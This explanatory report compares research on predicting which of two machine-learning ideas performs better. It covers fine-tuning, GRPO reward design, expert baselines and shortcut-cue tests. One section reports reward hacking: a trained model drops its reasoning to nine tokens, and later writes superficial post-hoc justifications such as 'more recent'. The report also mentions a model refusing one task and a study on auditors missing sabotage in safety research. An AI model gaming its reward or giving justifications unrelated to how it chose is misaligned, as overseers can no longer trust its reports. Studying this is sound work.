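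- **Same removal of ties.** Suppose 40 of 100 pairs are nearly tied and a model gets half of them right, along with 80% of the other 60. It scores 68% on the full set and 80% once the near-ties are gone. Bansal and colleagues saw this with real predictions of whether a change would help or hurt, where leaving out the smallest changes raised the accuracy of all five models. It also matters whether the model could answer "equal".
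- **Same test set.** When two models answer the same pairs, only those where one is right and the other wrong bear on which is better. Take a lead of 15 pairs out of 300. If the models split 25 pairs 20 to 5, the lead is hard to put down to luck, but if they split 105 pairs 60 to 45, luck could easily explain it.

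## Training a model to pick the winner

Off-the-shelf GPT-4.1 did poorly at naming the winner of an idea pair. Wen and colleagues tried to improve it by giving it summaries of related papers and by fine-tuning it on past pairs with known winners. Both helped, but fine-tuning helped much more. The accuracies below are strict unless labeled "averaged".

### Finding related papers

The retrieval system works in a loop. Take the choice between a role-play jailbreak and one that translates the request into a rare language.

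1. A language model reads the research goal, both ideas and the results of any earlier searches, and decides whether it has enough information to stop. If not, it writes a new query. At least one of the ideas is new, so no earlier paper compares the two directly. The query can instead ask for indirect evidence, such as how well safety training works in rare languages, or for work on one component of the new idea.
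2. Exa, a search engine that accepts questions in ordinary language, returns the 15 most relevant papers from before 1 June 2024.
3. The language model summarizes the full text of each paper with the query in mind.
4. It labels each summary relevant or irrelevant, and the system discards the irrelevant ones.

GPT-4.1 scored much higher with summaries of whole papers than with abstracts alone, which earlier systems had used. On 600 test pairs, it scored 53.0% with summaries, 38.8% with abstracts, and 42.0% with no papers. Abstracts are short and mostly describe what a method achieved. They usually leave out ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much it contributed. Ablations are useful when a new idea reuses that part. The bias toward older ideas that Wen and colleagues saw with abstracts may have arisen because a search finds favorable abstracts for an existing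 method and none for a new one.

A gain of 11 points on 600 pairs is too large to attribute to chance, but it could come partly from more consistent answers. The comparison covers only the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the papers add afterward. Later results could also have leaked in, because authors often revise papers after posting them. If the system downloaded the newest version, a paper from early 2024 could include those results.

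### Fine-tuning on past winners

For fine-tuning, Wen and colleagues used their 6,000 training pairs. Each example gives the model the research goal, the two ideas and the retrieved summaries, followed by the correct answer. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the loss:

loss = −log(probability given to the actual winner).

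If the role-play won, the loss (using natural logarithms) is 0.11 if the model gave it a 90% chance of winning, 0.51 if it gave 60%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. Confident mistakes therefore lead to the largest corrections. The examples contain no explanation of why an idea won.

This training raised GPT-4.1's score on the test pairs from 51.9% to 77.0%. (A table in the same paper gives the starting score as 51.4%.) Training on the same data raised the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

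Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from better reasoning and more recent knowledge. GPT-3.5's training data ends in September 2021, so it doesn't cover many of the methods that papers from 2024 use as baselines. The researchers also argue that GPT-3.5's small gain is evidence against trivial shortcuts in the data, because a fairly capable model would have learned them. This argument works well for shortcuts visible in the text itself, such as length, but is weaker for shortcuts that depend on recognizing recent methods, because GPT-3.5 couldn't have used those.

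### Fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning

Language models often do better on hard problems if they write out their reasoning before answering. Wen and colleagues had no collection of good reasoning about idea pairs, so they trained a model on its own reasoning, a technique that had worked in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 write several arguments for each training pair, discarded those that reached the wrong answer, and fine-tuned the model on one of the rest from each pair.

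The resulting model scored 48.0% when the argument was chosen at random and 47.8% when a language model chose it. Both scores are slightly below the untrained model's and almost 30 points below the score from training on labels alone.

Their explanation is that GPT-4.1's accuracy was near chance to begin with, so many of its arguments were unsound. Keeping only the arguments that pick the right winner wouldn't fix this. Suppose the model has a sound argument for 20 pairs out of 100 and guesses on the other 80. It gets the 20 right, along with about 40 of the guesses, so the filter keeps about 60 arguments, and two thirds of them justify a lucky guess. In mathematics, the same filter removes most bad arguments because they seldom end in the right number.

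Unsound arguments can't be the whole explanation, though, because every argument that passed the filter ended with the correct winner, and correct winners alone were enough to reach 77%. The length of the arguments probably matters too. When the model has to write several paragraphs before the label, most of the training goes into the wording of those paragraphs rather than the choice between the two ideas, and the argument makes the label obvious before the model reaches it. The model may therefore learn to write convincing justifications without learning which idea to justify.

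### A small model against GPT-5

Mule and colleagues tried label training on much smaller models, mainly Qwen3 8B, a downloadable model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights. They trained it on their leaderboard pairs in a single pass, setting aside a tenth of the data to choose the training settings. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. They gave the model no retrieved papers.

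The trained Qwen3 scored 77.1% on the 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. Its score is almost the same as the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's, but this is a coincidence because the two studies used different test pairs.

The table splits the scores by tier, from hard pairs to easy ones. The ideas in a hard pair are close together on their leaderboard. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.

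| Model | Hard (494 pairs) | Medium (284) | Easy (91) | All | All, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 18.4% | 26.1% | 11.0% | 20.1% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on labels | 70.9% | 85.6% | 84.6% | 77.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, RL only | 69.4% | 75.0% | 83.5% | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, written reasoning, then RL | 64.6% | 79.2% | 83.5% | 71.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on labels | 53.6% | 58.1% | 67.0% | 56.5% | 71.5% |
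| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.9% | 40.1% | 36.3% | 40.7% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5, high | 61.9% | 61.3% | 56.0% | 61.1% | 66.6% |

The trained models do better when the gap between the ideas is wider, but GPT-5 and Gemini don't. GPT-5 appears to get worse on the easy tier, but that tier has too few pairs to confirm it. The medium tier has enough pairs to show that GPT-5 doesn't improve the way the trained Qwen3 does.

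Most of Qwen3's lead over GPT-5 comes from pairs with a wide gap. Its averaged accuracy is 74% to GPT-5's 68% on hard pairs, 87% to 66% on medium pairs, and 88% to 59% on easy pairs.

This result is strange if GPT-5 is judging the merits of the methods, because large differences in merit should be easier to see. One likely explanation is that wide leaderboard gaps often come from factors the descriptions don't make obvious, such as a much larger model or several years of progress. A model trained on thousands of labeled pairs can learn to detect hints of these factors.

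Qwen3 also had an advantage specific to this test. Mule and colleagues kept the test ideas out of its training data, but the data included other ideas from many of the same leaderboards, so Qwen3 could learn what tends to win on each. GPT-5 did not get this training. On leaderboards from outside NLP, where Qwen3 had little such training either, the two models performed equally well.

Mule and colleagues tried putting the same three solved pairs, one from each tier, before every question they gave GPT-5. Its score changed by less than a percentage point at each reasoning setting, and at the highest it fell from 61.1% to 60.4%. This suggests that the question format wasn't what limited its score. But three examples contain very little information about what wins on hundreds of leaderboards.

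The choice of model to train also matters. Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size as Qwen3 and was trained on the same pairs, reached only 56.5%, 20 points below Qwen3. Their averaged accuracy differs by only 8 points, so about 12 of the 20 points come from Llama changing its answer more often when the order changes.

### Training the model to reason before answering

A model trained only on labels doesn't explain its choices. Mule and colleagues wanted a model that would, so they also trained Qwen3 with reinforcement learning. The model writes reasoning and then names a winner. A program can do the checking this training requires, which covers only the answer and the format.

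For each pair, the model writes four responses, and each gets a reward made up of three parts:

- +3 for naming the right winner, or −3 for naming the wrong one
- +0.5 for enclosing the reasoning in the required markers, or −0.5 for failing to
- +0.5 for labeling the answer as required, or −0.5 for failing to

Suppose all four responses have the right format, three name the right winner, and one doesn't. Their rewards are 4, 4, 4 and −2, with an average of 2.5. Subtracting the average gives +1.5 for each correct response and −4.5 for the wrong one. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong one less likely. If all four rewards are equal, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

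This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The standard version also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the four rewards. Mule and colleagues used two variants, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, and Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Neither variant's reward depends on the quality of the reasoning.

Early runs that used only reinforcement learning produced incomplete reasoning, so in later runs the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 on written examples of reasoning. Some examples came from papers that reported results for both methods and explained why one did better. A language model extracted each explanation and rewrote it as if someone were reasoning toward the answer. Only 170 training pairs, fewer than 2%, had such an explanation. GPT-5 generated the other examples by reasoning about 2,125 training pairs, and the researchers kept the 1,369 cases in which it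 chose the right winner.

Fine-tuning on these examples improved accuracy only a little. Qwen3 scored 25.3% when it reasoned without any training. Fine-tuning on the explanations from papers raised this to 37.5%, while fine-tuning on GPT-5's reasoning left it at 25.5%. Reasoning from a stronger model thus helped hardly more than GPT-4.1's own reasoning had in the earlier study. Reinforcement learning then produced most of the improvement. The model that started with explanations from papers reached 71.35% with either variant, and the one that started with GPT-5's reasoning reached 68.9%.

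### How the reasoning went wrong

Of the reinforcement learning runs, the one that skipped the written examples was the most accurate, at 72.7%, but its model ended up giving answers without any reasoning. After about 23,000 training steps, its responses became very long and its rewards fell sharply. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the required format and the answer, and the rewards recovered. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward without doing what its designers wanted.

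The researchers responded by penalizing outputs shorter than 600 characters and strengthening a term that discourages the model from moving too far from its original behavior. The model then repeated three or four sentences before giving its answer.

Starting with written examples helped only in some runs. The model kept producing coherent reasoning with DAPO, but with Dr. GRPO the reasoning got shorter during training and often became a superficial justification. For example, the model preferred an idea because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Both models scored 71.35%, so accuracy did not indicate whether the reasoning was good.

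The comment about recency may still reflect how the model was choosing. The newer idea won in 57% of the training pairs and the older one in 18%. In the rest, both ideas were from the same year. A model that could infer an idea's age from its content would do fairly well by choosing the newer one.

Even coherent reasoning may have little to do with how the model chose, because the model would earn the same reward if it picked a winner first and wrote a suitable argument afterward. Averaged accuracy was only about 3 points lower with reasoning than with label training, but it is not clear that the reasoning would give a user a real explanation.

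Reasoning didn't help the untrained 8-billion-parameter models much either. It raised Qwen3's strict accuracy by 5 points, but its averaged accuracy stayed at about 55%, so the model only became more consistent. Llama's strict accuracy fell by almost 3 points while its averaged accuracy rose by about 2. GPT-5's averaged accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest.

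### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning might teach a model new facts about methods, make its answers more consistent, or teach it which kinds of ideas tend to win.

New facts are probably the smallest part of what the model gains from training. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, so all 10,619 labels in the leaderboard training set hold at most about 1.3 kilobytes. That is enough for some general patterns but not for detailed facts about thousands of methods. The descriptions hold far more information, but in label training the loss depends only on the answer, which does little to make the model memorize them. The model's prior knowledge seems to matter a great deal, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 finished 23 points apart after training on the same pairs.

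Greater consistency accounts for much of the small models' improvement, but not all of it. On the pairs each model answered consistently, label training raised Qwen3's accuracy from 69% to 82% and Llama's from 58% to 81%. The trained models were also consistent on many more pairs, presumably including harder ones, so the real improvement may be larger. Inconsistency explains even less of GPT-5's lower score, because the model answered 89% of pairs consistently and was right on 69% of those.

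The probabilities the models assigned also improved. Mule and colleagues averaged the probabilities from both orders and measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The untrained Qwen3 scored 0.251, and label training brought this down to 0.168. The trained model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average, so its probabilities can't be taken literally.

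Much of the remaining gain probably comes from general patterns. If Qwen3 had learned what usually wins on NLP leaderboards, we would expect it to have a large lead on easy and medium pairs and to lose that lead outside NLP, and it does both. Such patterns can be useful, and an experienced researcher's intuition may depend on similar ones.

Mule and colleagues argue that their models' predictions also depend on the benchmark. The trained Qwen3 models were right to favor the Efficient Audio Transformer on the balanced version of AudioSet and to rank it lower on ESC-50. But this is only one example, and the transformer faced different competitors on the two leaderboards, so a model that used one ranking of the methods for every benchmark could also have been right on both.

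If the off-the-shelf models mainly lack exposure to past results, fine-tuning may not be the only way to provide it. Wang and colleagues studied a different task, predicting the gain from an intervention, and found that adding records of past experiments to the prompt could help more than changing the model or having it reason for longer.

### The models were from 2024 and 2025

All the off-the-shelf models in these comparisons came out in 2024 or 2025. Wen and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Their introduction also mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they left it out of the tests because its knowledge extends to November 2024. Mule and colleagues published in May 2026 but used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so their claim that small trained models outperform frontier models refers to frontier models from 2025.

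No 2026 frontier model appears to have a published score on either set of pairs. In October 2026, Bansal and colleagues wrote that fine-tuned models had the best results on research ideas, but they were summarizing earlier work. They tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on a different task, and all three did much better than chance. Testing such models on the old pairs would be inconclusive, because their training data may include the test papers.

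*IdeaReward* provides the closest comparison with newer models, though its labels come mainly from conference reviews and citations instead of benchmark results. Its two fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models score each idea separately, so the order of presentation can't affect the answer. The better one chose the idea that reviewers preferred in 67.8% of pairs, compared with 62.8% for Qwen3.8 27B, the best off-the-shelf model, and 58.0% for GPT-5.5. On pairs labeled by citations, it scored 72.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.8%. Fine-tuning thus still gave small models an advantage over some 2026 models on a related task. The advantage could be smaller for benchmark results, because reviewers' preferences are partly convention and a model may need examples to learn them.

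## Comparing the model with machine learning researchers

Judging the model's 77% accuracy requires knowing how well researchers would do on the same pairs. Wen and colleagues compared the model with human experts on 45 pairs, a small part of their test set. They report 64.4% for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with retrieval and 48.9% for the experts, a difference of seven pairs, which they call "a large margin" in the abstract.

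### Twenty-five researchers and 45 pairs

Most of the experts worked in NLP, so Wen and colleagues chose five popular NLP topics: long inputs, alignment (getting models to behave as intended), reasoning, agents, and efficient language models. Each topic had 6 to 12 pairs and its own five researchers. Seventeen of the 25 had published on their topic, and the other eight had read a lot about it. The researchers' records ranged from 2 to 90 papers and from 14 to more than 14,000 citations.

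For each pair, a researcher first said whether they had read about either idea before, then picked a winner and wrote down a reason. Each answer took 9.1 minutes on average. Wen and colleagues dropped three of the 225 answers because the researcher had read about both ideas, leaving 222. The human score of 48.9% comes from a majority vote of the five researchers on each pair. A second human score, 60.0%, counts only the answers of the researcher who did best on each topic.

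| Predictor | Right, out of 45 | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with retrieval | 29 | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 | 60.0% | – |
| Majority vote of five | 22 | 48.9% | 35% to 63% |

These are Wilson's intervals. The best researchers don't get one because Wen and colleagues picked them after seeing their scores.

The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64%), compared with 77% on the full test set. If its accuracy on these pairs were also 77%, it would get 29 or fewer right only about 4% of the time, so they are probably harder than average. The paper's introduction calls them "challenging" but doesn't explain why.

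### A lead of seven pairs

The two intervals overlap a lot, but that doesn't settle the matter. The system and the researchers answered the same pairs, so only those with one right and one wrong answer count here. With 29 right answers against 22, the system must have been the only one right on seven more pairs than the vote. Wen and colleagues don't report how many such pairs there were in total, so several results are possible:

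| Pairs with only one right | System right | Vote right | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 3.9% |
| 11 | 9 | 2 | 6.5% |
| 23 | 15 | 8 | 21% |

The last column assumes that the system and the vote are equally good, so each is equally likely to be the correct one on pairs where only one of them was right. The lead reaches the usual 5% level only if there were nine such pairs or fewer. The two would then have been both right or both wrong on at least 36 of the 45 pairs, which is unlikely if the vote was close to random guessing. Two predictors with these scores and unrelated errors would differ on about 23 pairs, and luck could then easily explain the lead.

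The system's lead over the best researchers is two pairs, which is hardly evidence of anything.

The system may well be better than the experts, and its 77% on all 1,585 pairs is far too high to be luck. The human score is the weak part of the comparison. If the true gap is as wide as the measured one and the system's errors are unrelated to the experts', a test with about 160 pairs would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. With five researchers per pair, that test would take around 120 hours of expert time and cost about $4,400 at the study's rate of $50 a person, which is less than Si and colleagues paid to have two ideas implemented.

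### Why the vote didn't help

Wen and colleagues report that a researcher's answer matched the majority 75.1% of the time, and they compare this with the 75.8% agreement on paper decisions at NeurIPS 2021. But each researcher's own vote counts toward the majority, so some agreement is automatic. If five people voted by tossing coins, the majority would have 3.44 votes on average, so each person would match it 69% of the time. The researchers shared some opinions, since 75.1% is more than chance would give on 45 pairs, but those opinions didn't help them predict which idea would perform better.

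The paper doesn't give the average score of a single researcher. Based on the two published figures, it was probably about 49%, assuming the votes were equally one-sided whether the majority was right or wrong.

A vote improves on individuals only if they have some insight and make different mistakes. If each researcher were right 60% of the time with unrelated errors, a vote of five would be right 68% of the time. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) found an extreme case of shared mistakes outside machine learning, in A/B tests, where a company shows two versions of something to different users and measures which does better. Fifteen practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of 50 tests. Even their high-confidence answers were right only 49.3% of the time. They agreed with one another so often that their fifteen opinions carried less information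 than two independent ones would.

Wen and colleagues call the score of the best researcher on each topic a "ceiling" for people, but choosing the best of five afterward raises the score even if none of them has good judgment. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing by coin toss would get 6.2 right on average, or 69%. The best researchers got 60.0%, which gives no reason to think that any of them had a talent for predicting the better idea. They weren't necessarily worse than chance, because the gap is only about four pairs across all topics, and the best score in a group tends to be lower when its members partly agree.

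### Unequal conditions

The system had the advantage of the retrieved papers and of training on 6,000 solved pairs. The paper mentions no search tools or solved practice pairs for the researchers. Nine minutes is also very little time to compare two unfamiliar methods. The researchers' $50 payment didn't depend on accuracy. The students who checked the dataset had a stronger incentive to be accurate, because they lost $3 for each error another checker caught, and that checker earned $3.

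The strict scoring rule put the system at a disadvantage, since the researchers answered each pair only once. The system's averaged accuracy, which is fairer to compare with theirs, lies between 64.4% and 82.2%. It is probably near the lower end, because the fine-tuned Qwen3 in the leaderboard study by Mule and colleagues was consistent on 94% of pairs, and the same consistency here would add only about 3 points to the 64.4%.

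The researchers also had the benefit of hindsight. Every pair includes an idea published after the system's knowledge cut-off but before the researchers took the test. Wen and colleagues excluded an answer only if the person had read both ideas, so someone who had read just the newer paper could have already seen the result. Any advantage this gave the researchers did not raise their vote above chance.

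Unlike all of these annotators, a researcher deciding what to work on usually knows the proposal in detail, can look things up for days, and can ask a colleague who has tried something similar. For the 45 pairs, the annotators judged other people's ideas quickly from summaries.

### Expert ratings before and after execution

Si and colleagues studied expert ratings of full written proposals, which 43 researchers then carried out. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher named their preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, so nobody could choose an idea because it looked promising. Afterward, 58 reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects.

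| Source of the idea | Effectiveness before | Effectiveness after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (19 ideas) | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| Language model (24 ideas) | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |

On the ten-point form for finished projects, 6 means noticeable improvements over baselines in some settings, 5 means mixed results, and 3 means mostly on par with the baselines. The experts therefore expected noticeable improvements from the language model's ideas, but the results fell between mixed and on par. The language model's 1.2-point lead before execution was too large to attribute to chance, while the small human lead after execution could be due to chance. Anyone who had used the experts' ratings to choose between the two groups would have picked the language model's ideas and got no better results.

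Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the drop. Reviewers judged the projects in both groups about equally faithful to the original idea, at 6.5 and 6.4 out of 10, and gave both groups' code the same average score. The researchers did change some experiments, and in six of the language model's projects they replaced a planned human evaluation with automatic scoring, which was cheaper and faster. Leaving out those six projects hardly affects the result, as the language model's ideas still dropped 1.9 points more than the human ones.

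The correlations in the table measure how well the experts could tell better ideas from worse ones within each group. Both are close to zero, but with so few ideas the 95% intervals are wide, from about −0.25 to 0.54 for the language model's ideas and from −0.44 to 0.47 for the human ones. Reviewers also disagree with each other, which pulls any correlation toward zero. The experts may have had a moderate ability to predict effectiveness that a study this small couldn't detect. The evidence that they failed to predict the difference between the two groups is stronger.

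Wen and colleagues reused some of these projects to test their system on unpublished ideas, but they report no human predictions for the same pairs.

### Choosing experiments is a different skill

Models have since beaten experts in a test that gives people far better conditions. TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) has eight tasks on work such as selecting training data and pre-training a language model. In each task, a person or a model tries to get the best score within 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall. The participant describes an experiment, a coding agent runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results, and the participant then decides what to try next. The coding agent runs on Claude Opus 4.8 for every participant.

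The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field. They weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task. The human baseline is their best attempt, while a model's result is the average of six attempts.

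Jaffe and Sherburn measure the relative efficiency of two attempts by comparing the chip time each took to reach the weaker attempt's final score. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The estimates for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were 1.7 and 1.6, but their intervals include 1, which means equal efficiency.

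The interval for Opus 5.5 is wide because there are only eight tasks and the results differ greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight, but scoring everyone on the other seven barely changes its figure. The 2.3 comes from an indirect comparison, in which Jaffe and Sherburn measured the newest models against Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the results into human terms. They did this because a direct comparison can't measure further improvement once a model passes the expert's best score.

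The models' main advantage over the experts was speed. At the end of the budget, Opus 5.5's improvement over a naive starting solution was only 1.14 times the best expert's. Including chip time, an attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

This comparison doesn't measure how well the model or the researchers predict results. Suppose someone needs the best of five learning rates but can't predict which it is. They can start five short runs, drop the worst three early and finish the other two. They will usually find the best setting, with somewhat more chip time than someone who predicted it and ran one experiment. But in a test on idea pairs, they would score no better than chance. Conversely, someone could rank other people's proposals very well and still do badly on TasteVal because they never think of anything good to run.

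Interpreting results also matters, and the experts did it better than the models. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway. The best human attempts averaged about 49 proposed experiments, twice as many as Opus 5.5, but the automatic check on descriptions rejected more of the human proposals, mostly for leaving out details.

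Prediction helps because nobody has to run an experiment whose outcome they already know. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results. It was also 1.38 times as efficient as before, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so the improvement may not be real. The model also searched the literature more widely, which could have helped as much as the predictions.

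They tested prediction separately as well, using 1,173 experiments from 120 earlier attempts at four of the tasks. A model received the description of the task and the new experiment, along with the earlier experiments in that attempt and their scores, and had to predict the next score. The error measure is

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between consecutive earlier scores.

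If the scores in an attempt had been moving by 0.02 at a time and a prediction was off by 0.01, the scaled error would be 0.5. Jaffe and Sherburn cap each error at 2 so that a few very bad predictions don't dominate the average. Using the last score as the prediction gives an average error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster could not get below about 0.211, because results vary between repeated runs. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this limit by running 24 experiments nine more times each. The best models have an error of around 0.41, about halfway between 0.608 and 0.211.

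The models can therefore predict scores much better than a forecast of no change, but it is unknown whether they do so better than people. The human experts proposed some of the 1,173 experiments, but the paper reports no forecasts from them. Their forecasts would have made a better human comparison than the 45 pairs, since each expert had spent days on the problem and knew the results of the earlier experiments.

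### How well researchers predict

The 45-pair test is the most direct evidence, and it is consistent with anything from rather poor judgment to a modest ability to pick winners. The interval for the vote's accuracy includes 60% but not 75%. The study by Si and colleagues makes it less likely that the researchers did badly only because they saw just summaries, since its experts also misjudged full proposals.

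Other studies are consistent with these findings, though they address different questions. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found that researchers and AI models both predicted the results of AI safety experiments poorly. In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) matched experts to questions about experiments in their own fields. The experts' accuracy was about 20%, and the models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%.

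Researchers do better when they are tested on whether they agree with other researchers. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 comparisons of AI safety proposals, with labels based on experienced researchers' preferences, and estimates that human researchers would agree with 77% of the labels. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) reports a small pilot in which ten participants chose between a direction that a paper's authors had recommended and an alternative. They picked the authors' choice in 58 of 95 answers (61.1%) and declined to answer another 13 times. These figures don't measure whether researchers know what will work, because no experiment decided which answer was right, and in the A/B tests agreement did not predict accuracy.

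Research experience may help predict results in ways that comparisons between published ideas don't measure. Both ideas in a published pair have already passed through several rounds of human judgment, because someone thought each was worth trying and usually dropped other ideas first. Experience may be most useful for rejecting hopeless ideas early, and those never reach a results table. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score most, although it matters a great deal for becoming one. Measuring this part of researchers' judgment would require collecting the ideas they reject and testing those too.

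## Checking whether the predictor relies on superficial cues

A model could get most idea pairs right just by identifying which idea is the new method, because papers usually report that their new method beats the baselines. Accuracy alone would not distinguish this shortcut from predictions based on why methods work. Wen et al. and Mule et al. both checked their predictors for this shortcut and a few others, such as favoring the longer description. Accuracies below are strict unless labeled "averaged".

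### How often the new method wins

Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, counted such wins in 28 papers on methods for choosing a model's input variables. In the 25 papers with usable results, the new method beat every baseline on 78% of the datasets on average, and only one paper reported a figure below half. The new method's win rate against any single baseline was probably higher, since a win required beating all of them. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* describes a similar pattern from its own survey, in which papers often reported a new method as better than existing ones and never as worse.

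If the conference pairs are similar, always choosing a paper's own method would do about as well as the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which scored 77%.

Among the 869 leaderboard test pairs from Mule and colleagues, the newer idea won in 482, the older idea won in 185, and both ideas came from the same year in 202. Someone who knew only the publication years could pick the newer idea and guess at random when the years matched. They would get about 482 + 101 = 583 pairs right, or 67%. On the same pairs, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting has an average accuracy of 66.6%. The fine-tuned Qwen3 has 79.9%, so it must be using something besides the year.

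Even without dates, a description can reveal an idea's age. An idea that adapts a large language model probably came after one that trains a small network from scratch, and an idea unlike anything in the predictor's training data is probably new.

### How a split test works

To test for a cue, Wen and colleagues divide the pairs by whether the cue favors the winner or the loser, then compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, and the newer idea won in 700 of them. Three imaginary models all score 70% overall:

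| Model | Newer idea won (700 pairs) | Older idea won (300 pairs) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the newer idea | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Ignores age and is right 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Picks the newer idea on 40% of pairs and judges the rest | 82% | 42% | 70% |

The last row follows from a simple formula. Let *c* be the share of pairs on which the model just follows the cue, and *j* its accuracy when it judges the ideas instead:

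accuracy where the cue favors the winner = *c* + (1 − *c*)*j*

accuracy where the cue favors the loser = (1 − *c*)*j*

The gap in accuracy between the two groups is *c*, so a gap of 40 points means that the cue decided 40% of the pairs. This assumes that the model's judgment is equally good in both groups, which may not be true. Wen and colleagues argue that it is harder to recognize that an idea doesn't work when the idea is complicated, so a model might do worse on pairs where the complicated idea fails even if it had no bias toward complicated ideas.

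### Age, length, famous names and mathematics

Wen and colleagues designed three tests themselves, based on biases they thought human experts might have.

They tested for recency bias by splitting the test set into pairs where the newer idea won, pairs where the older idea won, and pairs published within three months of each other. They report that the system's accuracy wasn't sensitive to recency. They tested for length bias by splitting the pairs by whether the winner had the longer description. They found a slight bias toward longer ideas, although the system could still identify many long, ineffective ones.

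The third test added the names of ten famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of the losing ideas. A model that favored famous names would then pick more losers, but the system largely kept its accuracy. This design is cleaner than a split because only the names change. However, the descriptions used for fine-tuning presumably didn't include laboratory names, so the model couldn't have learned from them that famous laboratories tend to win. The test rules out a strong preference from GPT-4.1's original training, but that was a less likely problem than a shortcut learned from the 6,000 labeled pairs.

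For mathematics, they selected pairs in which the more mathematical idea had lost, and report that these pairs often misled the human experts but not the system. The experts judged only 45 pairs in total, so the finding about them is based on some fraction of those. There is stronger evidence for the system, which scored 79.7% on test pairs where the more mathematical idea won and 73.8% on the rest.

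### The 289 features a language model proposed

Researchers can only test for the cues they think of. To widen the search, Wen and colleagues took five random pairs of ideas at a time, put the ideas the system had preferred in one group and those it had rejected in another, and asked a language model how the groups differed. They repeated this 500 times and treated each answer as a hypothesis about a feature the system might favor, such as being more specific to one domain.

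The language model then went through the test set and answered, for each hypothesis, whether the winning idea had more of that feature than the losing one. Across the 289 hypotheses they kept, the system averaged 81.3% on pairs where the answer was yes and 68.5% on the others. These are some of the examples they list:

| The winning idea... | Accuracy where true | Accuracy elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
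| has a more novel conceptual framework for learning and transferring knowledge | 81.6% | 61.2% | 20.4 |
| is more specific to one domain, with detailed mechanisms | 80.6% | 62.0% | 18.6 |
| has an architecture and training more tailored to one kind of data | 83.2% | 64.6% | 18.6 |
| has a more detailed technical description | 77.9% | 70.6% | 7.3 |
| uses more advanced mathematics | 79.7% | 73.8% | 5.9 |

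Wen and colleagues flagged a feature if the system's accuracy on the second group fell below 62%. They flagged 34 features and cleared the other 255 (88%). They conclude that the system has a slight, possibly justifiable bias but is generally robust.

The number of flags depends heavily on the threshold, and the paper gives no reason for choosing 62%. The 34 flagged features average 61.3%, so most are barely below the line, and a threshold of 60% would have flagged a dozen of them at most. The test also uses only accuracy in the second group, not the gap. The feature about architectures tailored to one kind of data passes with a gap of 18.6 points, three times the gap for mathematics. Many of the hypotheses also overlap, so the 255 cleared features aren't all separate successes. Even in the short list above, two are about how specialized an idea is.

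The average gap of 12.8 points is more informative. By the formula above, we would expect a gap of this size if the average feature decided about one pair in eight. The system errs about 1.7 times as often on pairs where the feature doesn't favor the winner (31.5% against 18.7%), which seems more than slight. But none of these features alone can account for most of the system's success. If the two groups were the same size, so that the feature gave no information about the winner, the system would still score about 75% on average.

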